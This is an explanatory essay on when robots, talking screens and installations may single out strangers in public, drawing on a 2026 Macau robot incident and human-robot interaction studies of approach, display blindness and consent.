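# How an AI should behave when it singles out strangers in a public space

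## What it means for a machine to single someone out

Singling someone out means choosing one person among those present and directing speech, movement or content at them when they have not asked for it. Street sellers, buskers and charity canvassers have long done this. Robots, talking screens and art installations now do it too, since a camera and an AI model are enough to find a person in a crowd and compose a remark about what they are wearing. The person a machine picks is the *target*. The *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys the machine and sets its task. A *bystander* is anyone within the machine's reach who did not come to use it, including a target who has not agreed to take part. Whether an operator may let a machine do this is an ethical question and, in some places, a legal one. Answering it first requires deciding whether the machine has singled anyone out,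 which is not always obvious.

### The Macau incident

At about nine in the evening on 5 March 2026, a woman in her seventies stopped in a narrow pedestrian lane in the Patane district of northern Macau to look at her phone. When she turned round, a humanoid robot was standing behind her with its lights on. It belonged to a tutoring centre that used it for promotion. Police told Lusa that an employee of the centre was operating it (*Woman hospitalised after incident with humanoid robot*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Macau Police Detain Humanoid Robot After 'Harassing' 70-Year-Old Woman* (2026) identifies the robot as a Unitree G1, a Chinese model that is 127 centimetres tall and weighs 35 kilograms, though some other outlets say only that it resembled one.

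The woman shouted at the robot. CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* (2026) quotes her, in translation, as asking, "With so many other things to do, why bother me?" She also complained that it was making her heart race. The robot raised its arms. She felt unwell and went to hospital with the head of the centre, who took her home in the early hours. The robot had not touched her, she had no injuries and she pressed no charges. Police led the robot away and reminded its operator, a man in his fifties who said he had been running a test, not to alarm passers-by.

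Accounts differ on who or what was steering the robot. Asia Business Daily's *It Snuck Up Behind an Elderly Woman* reports that the man was controlling it remotely. Macau Daily Times' *Lawmakers seek tighter safety rules after humanoid robot startles pedestrian* reports that the centre's representative described a mix of programmed movement and remote control. Asianet Newsable reports autonomous programming with remote supervision, which could mean only that a man was watching, ready to step in. Remote control of a robot by a human, in whole or in part, is called *teleoperation*. It remains unclear how much the robot was teleoperated that night.

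According to the operator, nobody picked the woman out. The robot was leaving, she had stopped in the middle of the way, and it waited because it could not get past her quickly. She believed it was following her. The operator had good reason to tell the story that way, but the police gave much the same version, and nothing in the published facts contradicts it. If this is true, a person can feel singled out, and suffer for it, although no one selected her. It is harder to explain what came next as waiting. The robot lifted its arms in front of the woman as she shouted, with a crowd around them, and as far as anyone present could tell, its movements were aimed at her.

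Two Macau legislators, Chao Ka Chon and Kou Ngon Seng, responded by calling for registration, liability insurance, advance notice and better on-site supervision. They warned mainly about system failures, algorithmic anomalies and operational errors. But according to the operator, nothing failed when the robot treated a person with her back turned as an obstacle and stopped short of her, as a well-built robot should.

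In two other incidents from 2026, robots drew the attention of people nearby without singling anyone out. The Korean article *귀신인 줄 알고 기절할 뻔* (서, 2026) reported in November that a hospital in Nanjing had removed a long-haired guide robot after its lifelike looks and eerie posture frightened visitors. The robot's presence scared them, but it had not picked anyone. *Humanoid Robot Begging on the Street?* (Yoo, 2026) describes a humanoid that knelt on a Chinese pavement in June with a coin tray in front of it, while a loudspeaker played an appeal for help to recharge, addressed to everyone who passed.

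### Five steps and what they cost

Singling someone out is a sequence of acts, and a machine can do some of them without the others. It *notices* people, *chooses* one and *addresses* her. It may *tailor* what it says or shows to what it perceives about her. Afterwards, the operator or a stranger with a phone may *keep or publish* a record of what happened.

Being noticed is a small imposition, but it affects everyone in view. To find one suitable person, a system has to look at all the others and rule them out, including those who would have taken another route had they known about the camera.

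A person in a crowd can count on strangers to leave her alone, but once a machine turns towards her she has to respond, even if only by looking away. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which a rubbish barrel on wheels was driven round a university café for five days and made 106 approaches. In 64 of them, people showed no interest and the robot withdrew. These figures can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary robot would be unwelcome, because the researcher at the joystick deliberately approached people who were busy, or approached from behind, to collect the full range of reactions. More tellingly, some approaches were unintended, because the person happened to be in the robot's path, as in the Macau case.

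A machine that addresses a stranger interrupts them. It can also frighten them, as it did in Patane, and it makes them answer or refuse in front of other people. Most people know how to brush off a man handing out leaflets, but it is much less clear what will make a robot stop, or whether it has understood.

Unlike a plain greeting, a tailored remark reveals to the target, and everyone in earshot, what the machine has concluded about her. A remark about a coat is usually harmless. A guess that she is sad can be worse for her if it is right than if it is wrong, though a wrong guess still leaves her to correct it or let it stand.

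Publishing a recording of someone can affect them after the rest of the encounter is over. The clearest evidence so far comes from cases where men, rather than machines, approach strangers. 404 Media reports that Joanne Gray, Marcus Carter and Ben Egliston collected 350 Instagram videos of unsolicited approaches to women in public or semi-public places for a study of how "pickup artists" use smart glasses. Because the sample includes only videos that were posted, it cannot show how common the practice is, but individual cases show its effects. A 25-year-old social worker in Vancouver told The Independent that she politely turned a man down in a fast-food restaurant and thought no more of it until a friend sent her a video of the whole conversation a week later. The encounter itself did her almost no harm, but the upload did. University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks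 for women* (2026) points out that posting such a video exposes a woman to many more people than the man who approached her. The law may not help women in this position much. Basu's *Is it illegal to make online videos of someone without their consent?* (2026) notes that in the UK even covert filming in public is not automatically unlawful.

People film robots more than they film most other people. A 16-second clip of the woman in Macau spread across social media, where people joked about the robot's "arrest" (Mok, *Robot 'arrested' after elderly woman startled and sent to hospital in Macau*). Sometimes the filming may be the purpose. In Cologne in October 2026, two young men allegedly livestreamed their humanoid robot touching a 16-year-old girl, according to the police statement in Robophilosophy's *Robot Allegedly Gropes Teen* (2026).

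### How a current system does it

After the café trial, Bu and colleagues built software from ordinary parts to make the choices that the researcher with the joystick had been making. It uses a camera that also measures distance. One program finds each person in the picture and follows them from frame to frame, and another reduces each body to a handful of points, such as the nose, ears and shoulders. The software ignores anyone who stays more than four metres away. It treats a moment as important when someone turns their head quickly, which it detects from the movement of those points, or when the robot comes within 1.2 metres of someone who has not looked up.

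It waits until then to send a few seconds of video, with a coloured box around one person, to a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text together and replies in text. The model writes a log estimating what that person is doing and whether she wants contact, then uses it to choose whether to approach, leave, or hold back and gather more evidence. The researchers ran all this on recordings, so the software has not yet disturbed anyone.

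*The World According to a Social Robot* (Sievers, 2026) describes a system that lets Pepper, a humanoid robot about as tall as a seven-year-old, talk to people about what it sees. A camera in its forehead takes a photograph every four seconds. When a person speaks, the robot turns the speech into text and sends it to an AI model with the latest photograph and the conversation so far. A synthetic voice then reads out the reply. The model has standing instructions to be curious about what the person is doing or carrying, keep its comments brief, and use the picture without describing it. In one trial, Pepper brought up the inscription on somebody's T-shirt. With the faster of the two companies' models, replies took about 1.7 seconds on average with a picture and 1.3 without, so including a picture added little delay.

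Sievers found that such remarks brought the machine "a step closer to the human world". That may well be true for a conversation partner at home who has dressed for the experiment, but it is weak evidence about strangers. The signals also go well beyond clothing. *Towards Multimodal Social Conversations with Robots* (2025) includes signs of a person's thoughts, feelings and identity, and argues that robots should adapt to them.

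Often a human is involved as well. CBS News notes that most of the impressive displays by humanoids are pre-programmed or remotely operated, and in the café the researcher sat in a corner with a laptop, passing for a student. Targets may have no way of knowing. *AI or Human?* (Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell, 2025) describes an experiment in which 34 people interacted with a laboratory robot run by either a language model or a hidden person. Over 136 encounters, they correctly identified which was running it 52 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The researchers had worked to make the two alike, down to delays that imitated typing, so a cruder system might be easier to identify. Participants mostly erred by taking the person for an AI, and they answered "AI" in roughly three quarters of the encounters, whichever was running the robot. Someone who hears an embarrassing remark from a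 robot will probably assume that no human chose to make it, and may be mistaken.

### Answering and beginning

Sievers's robot replies to a person who has spoken. An operator could make it speak first just by triggering the same process when somebody comes into view. This small technical change may make a large moral difference, because a person who starts a conversation has already chosen to take part in it.

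Some public systems mostly wait for people to start the interaction. The robot head in *A Case Study on the Acceptance of a Humanoid Robotic Head* (2026), which was shown in three public spaces, turns its eyes to the closest face while it waits, but it listens only after the visitor switches on the microphone. Its gaze singles someone out in a mild way, though it doesn't go on to speak. *Classification of User Satisfaction in HRI with Social Signals in the Wild* (Schiffmann, Jeschke and Richert, 2025) describes a museum robot in Bonn that idles under a blue light until visitors agree to recording. If it detects someone who has not agreed, it prompts them, and after agreement it opens the conversation when a person enters its area. This robot does start the interaction, though it begins with a request for consent and the people it addresses have come to look at exhibits.

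*Robot-Wearable Conversation Hand-off for Navigation* (2026) says that public assistants should keep to relevant tasks and offer social chat only on demand, partly because people are less willing to share personal preferences in public. It adopts this advice from an earlier team that tried out a robot host at a university and found little benefit in it. In *Agreeing to Interact in Human-Robot Interaction using Large Language Models* (2025), the models choose, based on the scene, whether the robot should greet a person, acknowledge them briefly or leave them alone.

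### A talking installation in a station hall

Macau is a difficult case to argue from because it is very uncertain whether anyone was chosen, so an imaginary case is clearer. A tall screen with a camera and a loudspeaker stands in the hall of a railway station at half past eight in the morning. Dozens of people are crossing the hall, and none of them has come to see it. It picks out one commuter, a woman in a red coat, and wishes her good morning. It tells her that her coat is the brightest thing in the building and that she looks as if her day has started badly. People turn round. A few stop to watch, and two start filming.

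All five steps are there, and the people involved want different things from them. The commuter wants to catch her train, and presumably to decide for herself who discusses her mood in public, though she may also be charmed. The other bystanders are briefly entertained, by her discomfort if she dislikes the attention. Some of them also end up in the background of the videos, and any of them could be singled out next. The operator wants attention for the installation, which can conflict sharply with the commuter's interests because a flustered commuter may hold a crowd better than a contented one.

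The operator also can't safely judge her feelings by how people have generally responded. Before the evening in Patane, the tutoring centre in Macau had taken its robot round the city's tourist sites for six months, to a broadly positive reception by its own account. But visitors at a famous ruin are out to see things, unlike a woman checking her phone in a residential lane after dark or most people in a station at half past eight.

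There are four main views on whether the installation may behave like this. The first is that it should stay silent until the commuter walks up to it or speaks to it. The second is that it may speak whenever a considerate stranger in the same hall would, but only in the way that stranger would. The third is that it may tailor its words to her coat and face as long as she remains anonymous. The fourth is that machines may address people who never asked if the setting is art or comedy. Examples range from gallery pieces to Rizzbot, a humanoid robot known for flirting with strangers and mocking them on video.

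## The view that a machine should wait to be approached

On the first of the four views, the screen in the station hall may light up, carry a sign and play its pictures to everyone. But it must wait for the commuter in the red coat to approach before it speaks to them, even if its remark would be kind or clever.

The argument starts from how strangers behave in public. Two strangers approaching on a pavement will usually glance at each other from a few metres away, then lower their eyes as they pass. The sociologist Erving Goffman named this *civil inattention* in *Behavior in Public Places* (1963). The glance shows that each has seen the other, and looking away shows that neither wants anything from the other. Goffman also observed that people who know each other need a reason not to speak when they meet, whereas strangers need a reason to speak. Being lost is a reason, and so is seeing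 someone drop a glove, but noticing someone's bright coat does not seem to be.

Some people are open to approach because of their role. Anyone may walk up to a police officer with a question without seeming presumptuous. People who hold the waiting view want machines to be approachable in the same way, but never to approach anyone first.

Refusing an approach also takes effort, and people do much of it before anyone speaks. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) points to research on street outreach workers, where passers-by accept or refuse contact through small adjustments in how they walk. The paper's own six hours of video, from a large European airport, show how badly machines manage this kind of coordination. Even cleaning robots, which were mopping the floor and not trying to approach anyone, could stop abruptly and leave people nearby unsure whether to go or to let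 the robot pass.

Another argument for waiting is that a machine can keep repeating an approach that upsets people. A human canvasser can see when people are upset, and in any case goes home at the end of the day. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, counted about 28 people a minute on a main path across a university campus. A talking screen beside that path that addressed one person in ten would address about 170 an hour, or 2,000 in a twelve-hour day if the flow kept up. If only one in a hundred of them were seriously bothered, that would be 20 people a day at one site, and an operator can install the same screen at fifty sites.

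Repetition multiplies the pleasant encounters as well as the unpleasant ones, so the number of encounters alone can't show that a machine should wait. The argument also has to show that an unwanted approach does more harm than a missed conversation. Someone who would enjoy talking to the screen loses little if it waits, because she can go up to it, but someone who would hate it can't avoid a remark the screen has already made. This holds only if people notice a silent machine and realise that they can use it.

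### Whether people notice a silent screen

People often do not look at public displays. The first study of this problem, from 2008, covered 46 large displays at 24 sites in three central European cities. It found that between 6 and 16 per cent of people looked at them, and only for a second or two, according to *Understanding Display Blindness in Future Display Deployments* by Memarovic, Clinch and Alt.

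A year later Müller, Wilmsmann and colleagues, in *Display Blindness*, looked for the reason at 11 displays in Münster. They watched passers-by, then asked 91 of them whether they had seen the display and what they expected it to show. At the university's own screens and in a municipal office, 44 of 46 people had looked. At the others, mostly in shops, shop windows and public telephones, 3 of 45 had. None of those 45 expected anything that would interest them, and many expected advertisements. *Display blindness* is the tendency to ignore screens one expects to be dull. The comparison is loose because the students already knew what their screens showed and the people in the municipal office were sitting in a waiting area. "Blindness" may also be too strong a word. Memarovic and colleagues describe a later study in which 22 people wore eye trackers in a shopping mall. All 22 looked at some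 displays, although 96 per cent of their glances lasted less than 0.8 seconds.

People who think a machine should wait can accept these figures. In their view, people who pass a screen of advertisements without looking have in effect decided to ignore it, and an operator who makes the screen call out to them overrides that decision. The operator would do better to show something worth looking at. People at the ignored screens in Münster most often asked for local information and news. A visible way to take part may also help. *Should Public Displays be Interactive?* compares two versions of a display on a city square. When the display simply ran through its content, 228 of 2,102 passers-by (11 per cent) watched, and when it had push-buttons, 257 of 1,676 (15 per cent) did.

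### Letting the passer-by set the pace

*Interactive Public Ambient Displays* (Vogel and Balakrishnan, 2004) sets out how a screen could move from the background into personal use in four stages. From a distance it is an *ambient display* of slowly changing general information, such as the weather. When someone walks past, *implicit interaction* begins. Sensors track where her body and head are and which way they face, and a faint vertical bar follows her across the screen, growing wider and more solid the more she faces it. Small flags on the bar mark anything that concerns her. If she faces the screen and stands still within about a metre of it, she enters *subtle interaction* and can open an item with a hand gesture. For *personal interaction* she steps close enough to touch the screen, and her body hides the small print from people behind her. She can leave at any point by turning and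 walking away, or hide the bar by raising her palm in a stop signal.

Only four office workers tried the prototype, wearing a hat and vest with markers for the sensors, so the trial is weak evidence about strangers in a hurry. The workers understood at once that the bar followed their bodies. But they sometimes left a phase by accident, by stepping back or turning too far, and this made them tentative.

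The bar is hard to reconcile with the view that a machine should wait to be approached. It reacts to a woman who has only walked past, and if she objects, she is the one who has to raise a hand, assuming she knows about the gesture. A strict holder of the view would remove implicit interaction, so that the screen changed only when somebody stopped in front of it.

*Looking Glass* (Müller, Walter and colleagues, 2012) gives a rough idea of what a machine would lose by waiting to be approached. The team put three screens in the windows of a Berlin shop for three weeks, with a simple game in which people knocked virtual balls about by moving their bodies. In one version, the screen played a video of somebody doing this, with the words "Step Close to Play", and started the game only when a person came within a metre. In the other, it reacted to anyone who came into the sensor's view. Players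 appeared as a mirror image, as a silhouette or not at all. The screens switched versions every half hour, and the team counted 502 interactions over 11 days.

| How the player appeared | Screen waited for her to step close | Screen reacted as she passed |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 79 | 150 |
| Silhouette | 59 | 87 |
| Not shown | 67 | 60 |

Reacting at once brought the shop 297 interactions and waiting brought 205, about a third fewer. The extra interactions all came from people seeing themselves. The mirror image drew the most people, but some users said they disliked being on camera, a complaint nobody made about the silhouette. Two girls who stepped close and suddenly saw themselves walked away, then played at the next window, where the screen showed silhouettes.

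Some of the loss comes from timing, which an operator can fix without addressing anyone. In a laboratory test, 16 people took 1.2 seconds on average to recognise that a mirror image was responding to them. Someone walking past also has to notice the screen and decide to play, and by then they have already passed it. In 18.5 per cent of the interactions with the screens that reacted at once, people had to turn round and walk back. Müller and colleagues recommend putting several screens in a row, so that someone who notices the first can stop at the second.

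*Uncovering the Honeypot Effect* (Wouters, Downs and colleagues, 2016) describes how people who are already using a machine unintentionally prompt passers-by to watch, come closer and join in. In Berlin, newcomers stood where they could see both the player and the screen, often a little to one side so that they did not appear in the picture. Those who joined in did so from behind, in a second or third row. They had time to work out what the machine was and whether they wanted to take part, which the commuter does not have when a screen remarks on her coat. But Gentile, Khamis and colleagues found that a large audience, or one that stood close and looked at the user, made people keep further from a display and spend less time with it.

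### Robots that invite by moving

A robot can attract people by moving, without speaking. In *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator*, Yu, Balci and colleagues (2026) placed three cube-shaped benches, two of them on motorised wheels, in the arcade of a university library that is also a tourist attraction. When visitors appeared, a researcher behind reflective glass started a recorded sequence of movements. A bench near the library door slid at 18 centimetres a second to join the other two in front of a sculpture, and the outer two turned inwards to form a shallow arc.

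The researcher did this 98 times in 26 hours over five days. Nobody noticed in 14 of these runs, people noticed but did not sit in 51, and somebody sat down in 33. These are counts of runs rather than people, because most visitors came in groups. The team's 55 interviews covered 148 people. Most of those who sat got up after a few seconds, having satisfied their curiosity. Thirteen people turned their attention to the sculpture, which most visitors normally passed by.

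This bench led people somewhere but did not approach them. In an earlier trial with 35 participants, the team tested a bench that wiggled on the spot and one that came towards people from a distance. People often overlooked the wiggling bench, and more of them stopped for the approaching one. The team also had a bench nudge seated strangers into talking to each other. One participant asked, "Why does the bench want to tell me what to do?" Seven thought the nudging was unnecessary or likely to make things feel unnatural, and three said it could help when they felt sociable but would bother them when they wanted to be alone.

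*Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) describes a study of two wheeled rubbish barrels, much like the one in the café trial, in Astor Place, a Manhattan square with café tables. For ten hours in autumn 2022, hidden operators steered the barrels among the tables and sometimes offered the barrels' services to people, such as someone finishing a burger. The researchers identified 274 interactions and interviewed 65 individuals or groups. They don't report how many people ignored the barrels, so it is unclear from the study what share of the people in the square welcomed them.

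The robot barrels did not always wait to be approached, but they still show that a machine has to say very little when its use is obvious. People waved the barrels over, whistled or held out rubbish. "You signal it, right? It comes to you," one of them explained. It was much less obvious who owned the barrels. The team wanted natural reactions, so it put up no notices, and people wondered who was running the robots and who would see the footage. Fourteen people raised privacy concerns about the cameras. One man went round asking who was doing this, then pulled a barrel over.

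The campus robot that Yu, Wang and colleagues built did less to attract attention. It looked like a delivery robot, a white box about 60 centimetres high. Its operators drove it up to a puddle full of leaves and left it there as if stuck. Lenses then flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the obstacle and a request for help. They could tell the robot aloud that it was safe to go on. Yu and colleagues chose this indirect method partly because bystanders in their earlier laboratory work had thought it impolite when a robot asked for help aloud.

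In 15.5 hours at three sites on the campus, people helped on 29 occasions. The team's estimates of foot traffic imply that about 13,000 people went by, or about one occasion for every 450 people. Partway through, the researchers added a waving flag and then a two-note beep. The beep made more people look, but neither led many more people to help.

The team also spoke to 21 people who had noticed the robot and walked on. Nine hadn't realised it needed help and three were in a rush. The other nine knew it was in difficulty but didn't help, mostly because it was someone else's property or because they felt unqualified. One thought "it would just be rude to touch it". Those who did help mostly enjoyed it.

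People paused to watch the benches in 83 of the 98 runs, but the comparison is uneven. The researcher started a run only when visitors were there, and tourists leaving a library have time to spare, unlike most people on a campus path between the bus and a lecture. An advertiser would call one response in 450 a failure. Someone who thinks a machine should wait to be approached would say that thousands of people had an undisturbed walk, and that nothing needs fixing unless some of them would have wanted what the machine offered.

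### When an invitation starts to press

A machine can bother people without making a sound. The flag on the campus robot could point repeatedly in one direction, which its designers meant as a nod to a particular person. This singles someone out as much as a spoken greeting would. A bench that rolls towards someone makes her stop or step round it. The Berlin screens sometimes split groups when one person stopped to play and the rest walked on, and the players got in other people's way. Screens that sense distance can also be designed to deceive people, which belongs with the discussion of tailoring.

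These projects also show how the pressure can grow. The bench team found that people overlooked a wiggle, so it moved on to a bench that travelled. The campus team began with lenses, added a flag when few people stopped, and then added a beep. They had good research reasons and stopped there, but an operator whose income depends on how many people stop would have a reason to continue.

People who hold this view can answer with a test of whether the machine would have done the same thing if the person had not been there. A screen that changes its picture every minute passes, but a bench that moves because someone has come down the path fails, as does a mirror image that follows her along a shop window. The machine may respond once she has stopped and turned to it, and it has to let her go when she walks off. The test is severe, as it would have ruled out all 98 runs of the benches and the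 most popular screens in Berlin. A milder version could allow silent reactions that are the same for every passer-by, such as silhouettes, because they don't call for an answer. Whether someone agrees to anything by stopping in front of a screen depends on the kind of consent at issue.

Even a machine that stays silent until approached may have to watch everyone to detect when someone has stopped. The Berlin screens' own recordings contained only depth images, to preserve anonymity, but totaled roughly 1,500 hours. A push-button would let people signal their interest without a camera.

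### The traveller who does not ask

Waiting is harder to defend when a person needs the machine but does not realise that it can help. A man who has missed his connection might stand under a station screen that could tell him which platform he needs, but take it for an advertisement. Memarovic and colleagues use the term *interaction blindness* for seeing a display without understanding that it is interactive. It seems to affect people on their own most. Nearly all the players in Berlin came in groups, and when Müller and colleagues interviewed some of the people who had walked past alone, very few had noticed the screens and none had realised that they could play. A lone traveller in an unfamiliar station may need help more than anyone else there and be the least likely to discover that the screen offers it.

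He may also know about the machine but hesitate to use it. Some people who left the campus robot alone thought it was not theirs to deal with, and a stranger to the station could easily feel the same about a machine in the hall, or be reluctant to try it in front of a queue. If the machine came up to him, as a robot in one shopping mall does with shoppers, he would not have to approach it himself.

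People who hold this view reply that the operator should tell everybody at once what the machine is for. A large sign reading "Ask me about trains", with a button under it, singles nobody out. In Berlin, the invitation to step close and play drew 205 interactions, even though nobody needed what was on offer. However, Müller and colleagues point out that text depends on language and takes effort to understand. A sign is also no use to someone who cannot see it. A spoken announcement to the whole hall every few minutes would reach more people, but it would somewhat disturb everyone.

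Defenders of this view can also argue that a mistaken silence is easier to remedy than a mistaken remark. If the screen stays silent when the man would have welcomed help, he can still check the departure board or ask staff or other travellers, but if it speaks to someone who wanted to be left alone, it can't take the remark back. This is a good argument when he only needs a platform number, but not when he is walking away from his bag or the last train is about to leave from the other side of the station, because he has no time to find help elsewhere. Almost anyone would call out to him then, and by Goffman's rule they would have a reason to. The waiting view can make an exception for such emergencies, but then the machine needs a way to tell what is urgent from what is merely useful. The obvious standard is what a considerate stranger would think worth an interruption.

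## The view that a machine may approach as a considerate stranger would

On this view, the screen in the station hall may speak first whenever a considerate person standing there would, as long as it speaks the way that person would. Such a person would call after the commuter in the red coat if they saw her drop a glove, and might say in passing that they liked the coat, but would not tell the whole hall that her day seemed to have started badly. So the installation could keep part of its remark, but would have to say it much more quietly.

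People often approach strangers without offending them. Passengers ask each other which platform they need, and shop assistants ask customers what they are looking for. A machine that isn't allowed to speak first can't help a traveller who has missed his connection and mistakes its screen for an advertisement.

A machine may even handle some parts of approaching strangers better than a person would. *Design of Moral Interactions for Service Robots in Public Environments* (Edirisinghe, 2024) describes trials of robots in two Japanese shops and at a children's event. One shop worker, who admitted that staff did not want to talk to some customers, would have been happy to leave those customers to the robot. A robot that offers help to everyone would reach them too. Some customers also found the robot easier to talk to than a clerk, and one said that a human assistant could make them feel obliged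 to buy something.

### Whether people enjoy being spoken to

People may also be wrong about how much they want to be left alone. In a study published in 2014, Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder asked commuters on Chicago trains and buses to talk to a stranger, to sit alone or to travel as they normally did. Those who talked reported the most pleasant journeys, although other commuters had predicted the opposite. Chicago Booth's *Nicholas Epley Partners With BBC to Replicate Groundbreaking Study* reports that participants expected only about 40 per cent of strangers to be willing to talk, but everyone they approached was willing.

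Schroeder, Lyons and Epley, in *Hello, stranger?* (2021), repeated the experiment with 383 commuters travelling into and out of London. The commuters rated their journeys against a normal day on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 0.89 for those asked to talk, 0.35 for those who sat alone and 0.41 for those who did as they pleased. Before boarding, the group asked to talk had predicted an average of 0.73, which was only slightly too low and was higher than the other two groups' predictions. The study therefore replicated the finding that talking is pleasant, but not the finding that people expect it to be unpleasant.

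The researchers suspected that the wording of the question explained the difference, so they asked another 148 commuters to imagine either having a conversation or trying to have one. Those who imagined having one rated the journey they expected at 1.00 on the same scale, and those who imagined trying rated it at 0.48. People seem to dread starting the conversation, when the other person may not be interested. This is probably the best psychological argument for letting a machine go first, because it would take over the part that people find hardest.

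Chatting with a person on a train is very different from being addressed by a talking screen. Most of these results come from people who started a conversation, but the commuter in the station hall would be the one spoken to. Epley and Schroeder did test this in a laboratory waiting room, where people approached by a stranger enjoyed the conversation as much as those who started it. But people in a waiting room have little else to do, and these had already agreed to take part in a study.

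The talkers on the trains could also choose whom to talk to. In London, 28 of the 127 people in the conversation group never talked to anyone. They mostly said they had trouble finding someone, not that anyone had turned them down. The high acceptance rate in Chicago therefore describes strangers whom another passenger had already judged approachable, and it doesn't justify expecting the same from everyone who walks past a camera.

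The Londoners who talked for longer also tended to enjoy their journeys more. That may only mean that good conversations last longer, but a one-sentence remark about a coat still offers little of what those commuters enjoyed. The Psychologist also suggests that regular commuters may avoid chatting for fear of getting stuck with the same person every day. A screen on the way to the platform would pose the same problem, because they would pass it on every trip.

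Only 14 per cent of the London participants said they regularly talked to other commuters. Schroeder and her co-authors see the worry about starting a conversation as a barrier to something people would enjoy. The worry is also useful, because someone who fears a rebuff approaches few strangers and chooses them with care. A machine has no such fear, so any restraint has to come from its operator.

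### A robot that approached shoppers

Satake, Kanda and colleagues (2009), in *How to Approach Humans?*, sent a humanoid robot up to people walking through a Japanese shopping mall. At first the robot simply headed for someone and spoke, and the researchers sorted the failures into four types. Some people were *unreachable*, because they had walked on before the robot got to them. Others were *unaware* that it was speaking to them. Some noticed it but were *unsure* whether it was addressing them in particular, and moved on. The rest understood that it was addressing them and *rejected* it.

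The team then built a method that predicts where each person is about to walk. For each person and each moment when the robot might meet them, the method estimates four things: how likely the person is to be willing to talk, how close to head-on the robot's approach would be, how likely the person is to be looking its way, and how certain their predicted path is. It multiplies these and picks the person and moment with the highest product.

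Multiplying the scores lets a convenient approach make up for a person's lower willingness. Suppose, with invented figures, that one shopper has a willingness of 0.9, but the robot would have to come from behind her, which scores 0.2. Another has a willingness of 0.5 but is walking straight towards the robot, which scores 0.9. If the other two terms are 0.8 for both, the products are about 0.12 and 0.29, and the robot goes to the less willing shopper. Someone also has the highest score even in a crowd where nobody wants to talk, so the robot will always approach someone unless the ranking includes a minimum score.

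The new method started a conversation in 33 of 59 attempts, compared with 20 of 57 for the simple one. Among the people who understood the approach, 27 per cent rejected it, compared with 29 per cent before. The following counts are calculated from those percentages.

| What happened | Simple method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation started | 20 | 33 |
| Person understood and rejected the robot | 8 | 12 |
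| Person was unreachable, unaware or unsure | 29 | 14 |
| All attempts | 57 | 59 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching people and making the robot's purpose clear to them. The robot got hardly any better at choosing people who wanted to talk, though there were so few refusals that a modest gain could easily have gone undetected. It received more refusals than before because more people understood what they were refusing. This was a clear engineering success, but it is much weaker evidence that the robot had learned to be considerate.

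The robot's response to avoidance is harder to defend. When people steered away, it showed more strongly that it intended to talk to them. The designers did this because someone who hesitates may simply be unsure whether the robot means her, and a clearer signal would settle that. But steering away can also be a polite refusal, and it's the one most people would use. A considerate stranger would let the person go, even if that meant missing a few who would have stopped.

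Newer systems that use language models, such as the software Bu and colleagues built after their café trial, at least include leaving as an option.

### The moment when a conversation begins

A considerate stranger also needs to know how late they can still back out. Shi, Shiomi and colleagues studied this in *Measuring Communication Participation to Initiate Conversation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2015) by watching ten pairs of students who were strangers to each other. One student played a visitor in a shop or a lobby, and the other played a host who came in to greet them. Across 200 of these openings, hosts nearly always walked straight up to a visitor who had noticed them. If the visitor had not noticed and the host had a product to explain, the host usually went to a spot from which both the visitor and the product were visible, as happened in 29 of 32 cases in the shop. Hosts whom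 the visitor had noticed there generally spoke from a little over two metres away.

According to Shi and colleagues, a conversation has begun once both people believe they are in it, which they show by where they stand and which way they face. The team programmed a robot to recognise whether the other person has taken up such a position and then to maintain its own. In a laboratory shop, people rated the robot's behaviour as more appropriate than two alternatives.

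This gives an operator a definite criterion. If the robot turns away before the woman has stopped and turned, she has only glanced at it, and there is no conversation to break off. If she keeps walking, she has not had to refuse anything. The students can't show how often people in a station would keep walking, though, because every visitor in the study was there to be met.

### When pretending works better

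In *Behavioral assessment of a humanoid robot when attracting pedestrians in a mall*, Okafuji, Ozaki and colleagues (2021) compared three ways of getting people to stop. In the summer of 2019 they put a robot about 30 centimetres tall on a table in the corridor of an Osaka mall, where it tried to attract more than 65,000 passers-by. It always turned to face the nearest person. On some days it raised a hand and said, "Hello! Please talk with me!" On others it sang and danced. On the rest it moved as if it had a headache and kept muttering, "I'm in trouble. What should I do?" Once someone had stood in front of it for three seconds, it talked about one of the mall's shops for up to 26 seconds and printed a voucher for a bottle of water.

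The muttering made the most people stop and kept them there longest. The team also had four human advertisers do the same job. The greeting and the dancing did about as well as the humans, and the muttering did better than any of them.

But the robot was not in trouble. People stopped because they thought it needed help, or were at least curious about whether it did, and they got an advertisement. A person who faked a headache to tell shoppers about a shop would not seem considerate. Okafuji and colleagues call the muttering a passive method, since the pedestrian is supposed to speak first, so a rule based only on who starts the conversation would allow it. The considerate-stranger view handles this case better because it also requires the approach to be honest, which an operator who counts how many people stop has reason to overlook.

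### What shops want from a robot

Before building a robot for a shop that sells a football team's merchandise, Edirisinghe's team interviewed the manager, the assistant manager and a shop assistant. All three wanted the robot to make shopping more enjoyable, give information and help out when the shop was short of staff. They also wanted it to tell customers off when necessary, a job they found stressful and did as rarely as they could. When they were uneasy about a customer but could not comfortably say so, they greeted the customer or tidied a nearby shelf while keeping an eye on them, which Edirisinghe calls *friendly monitoring*.

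The robot did much the same. For 13 days it patrolled the shop, greeted people over the shelves and offered to show them where things were. Like a considerate assistant, it offered help only to customers who did not look busy, although a hidden human operator had to judge who was busy. It fulfilled 53 of 57 requests for directions. The thesis classes 99.9 per cent of its working time as friendly in appearance. However, the robot spent only 72 of its 1,611 minutes giving directions and guiding people, and nearly all the rest roaming and approaching customers. It also checked faces for masks 194 times, because the trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic.

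The owner of a hat shop wanted a robot to advertise at the door, greet people and encourage them to try things on. He also hoped its presence would indirectly pressure customers who handled the hats roughly or came in with food. Edirisinghe's team gave him a robot that recognised what people were doing and complimented them. The robot said a hat looked nice when a customer picked it up, and that it looked great on her when she put it on. After three compliments it said goodbye.

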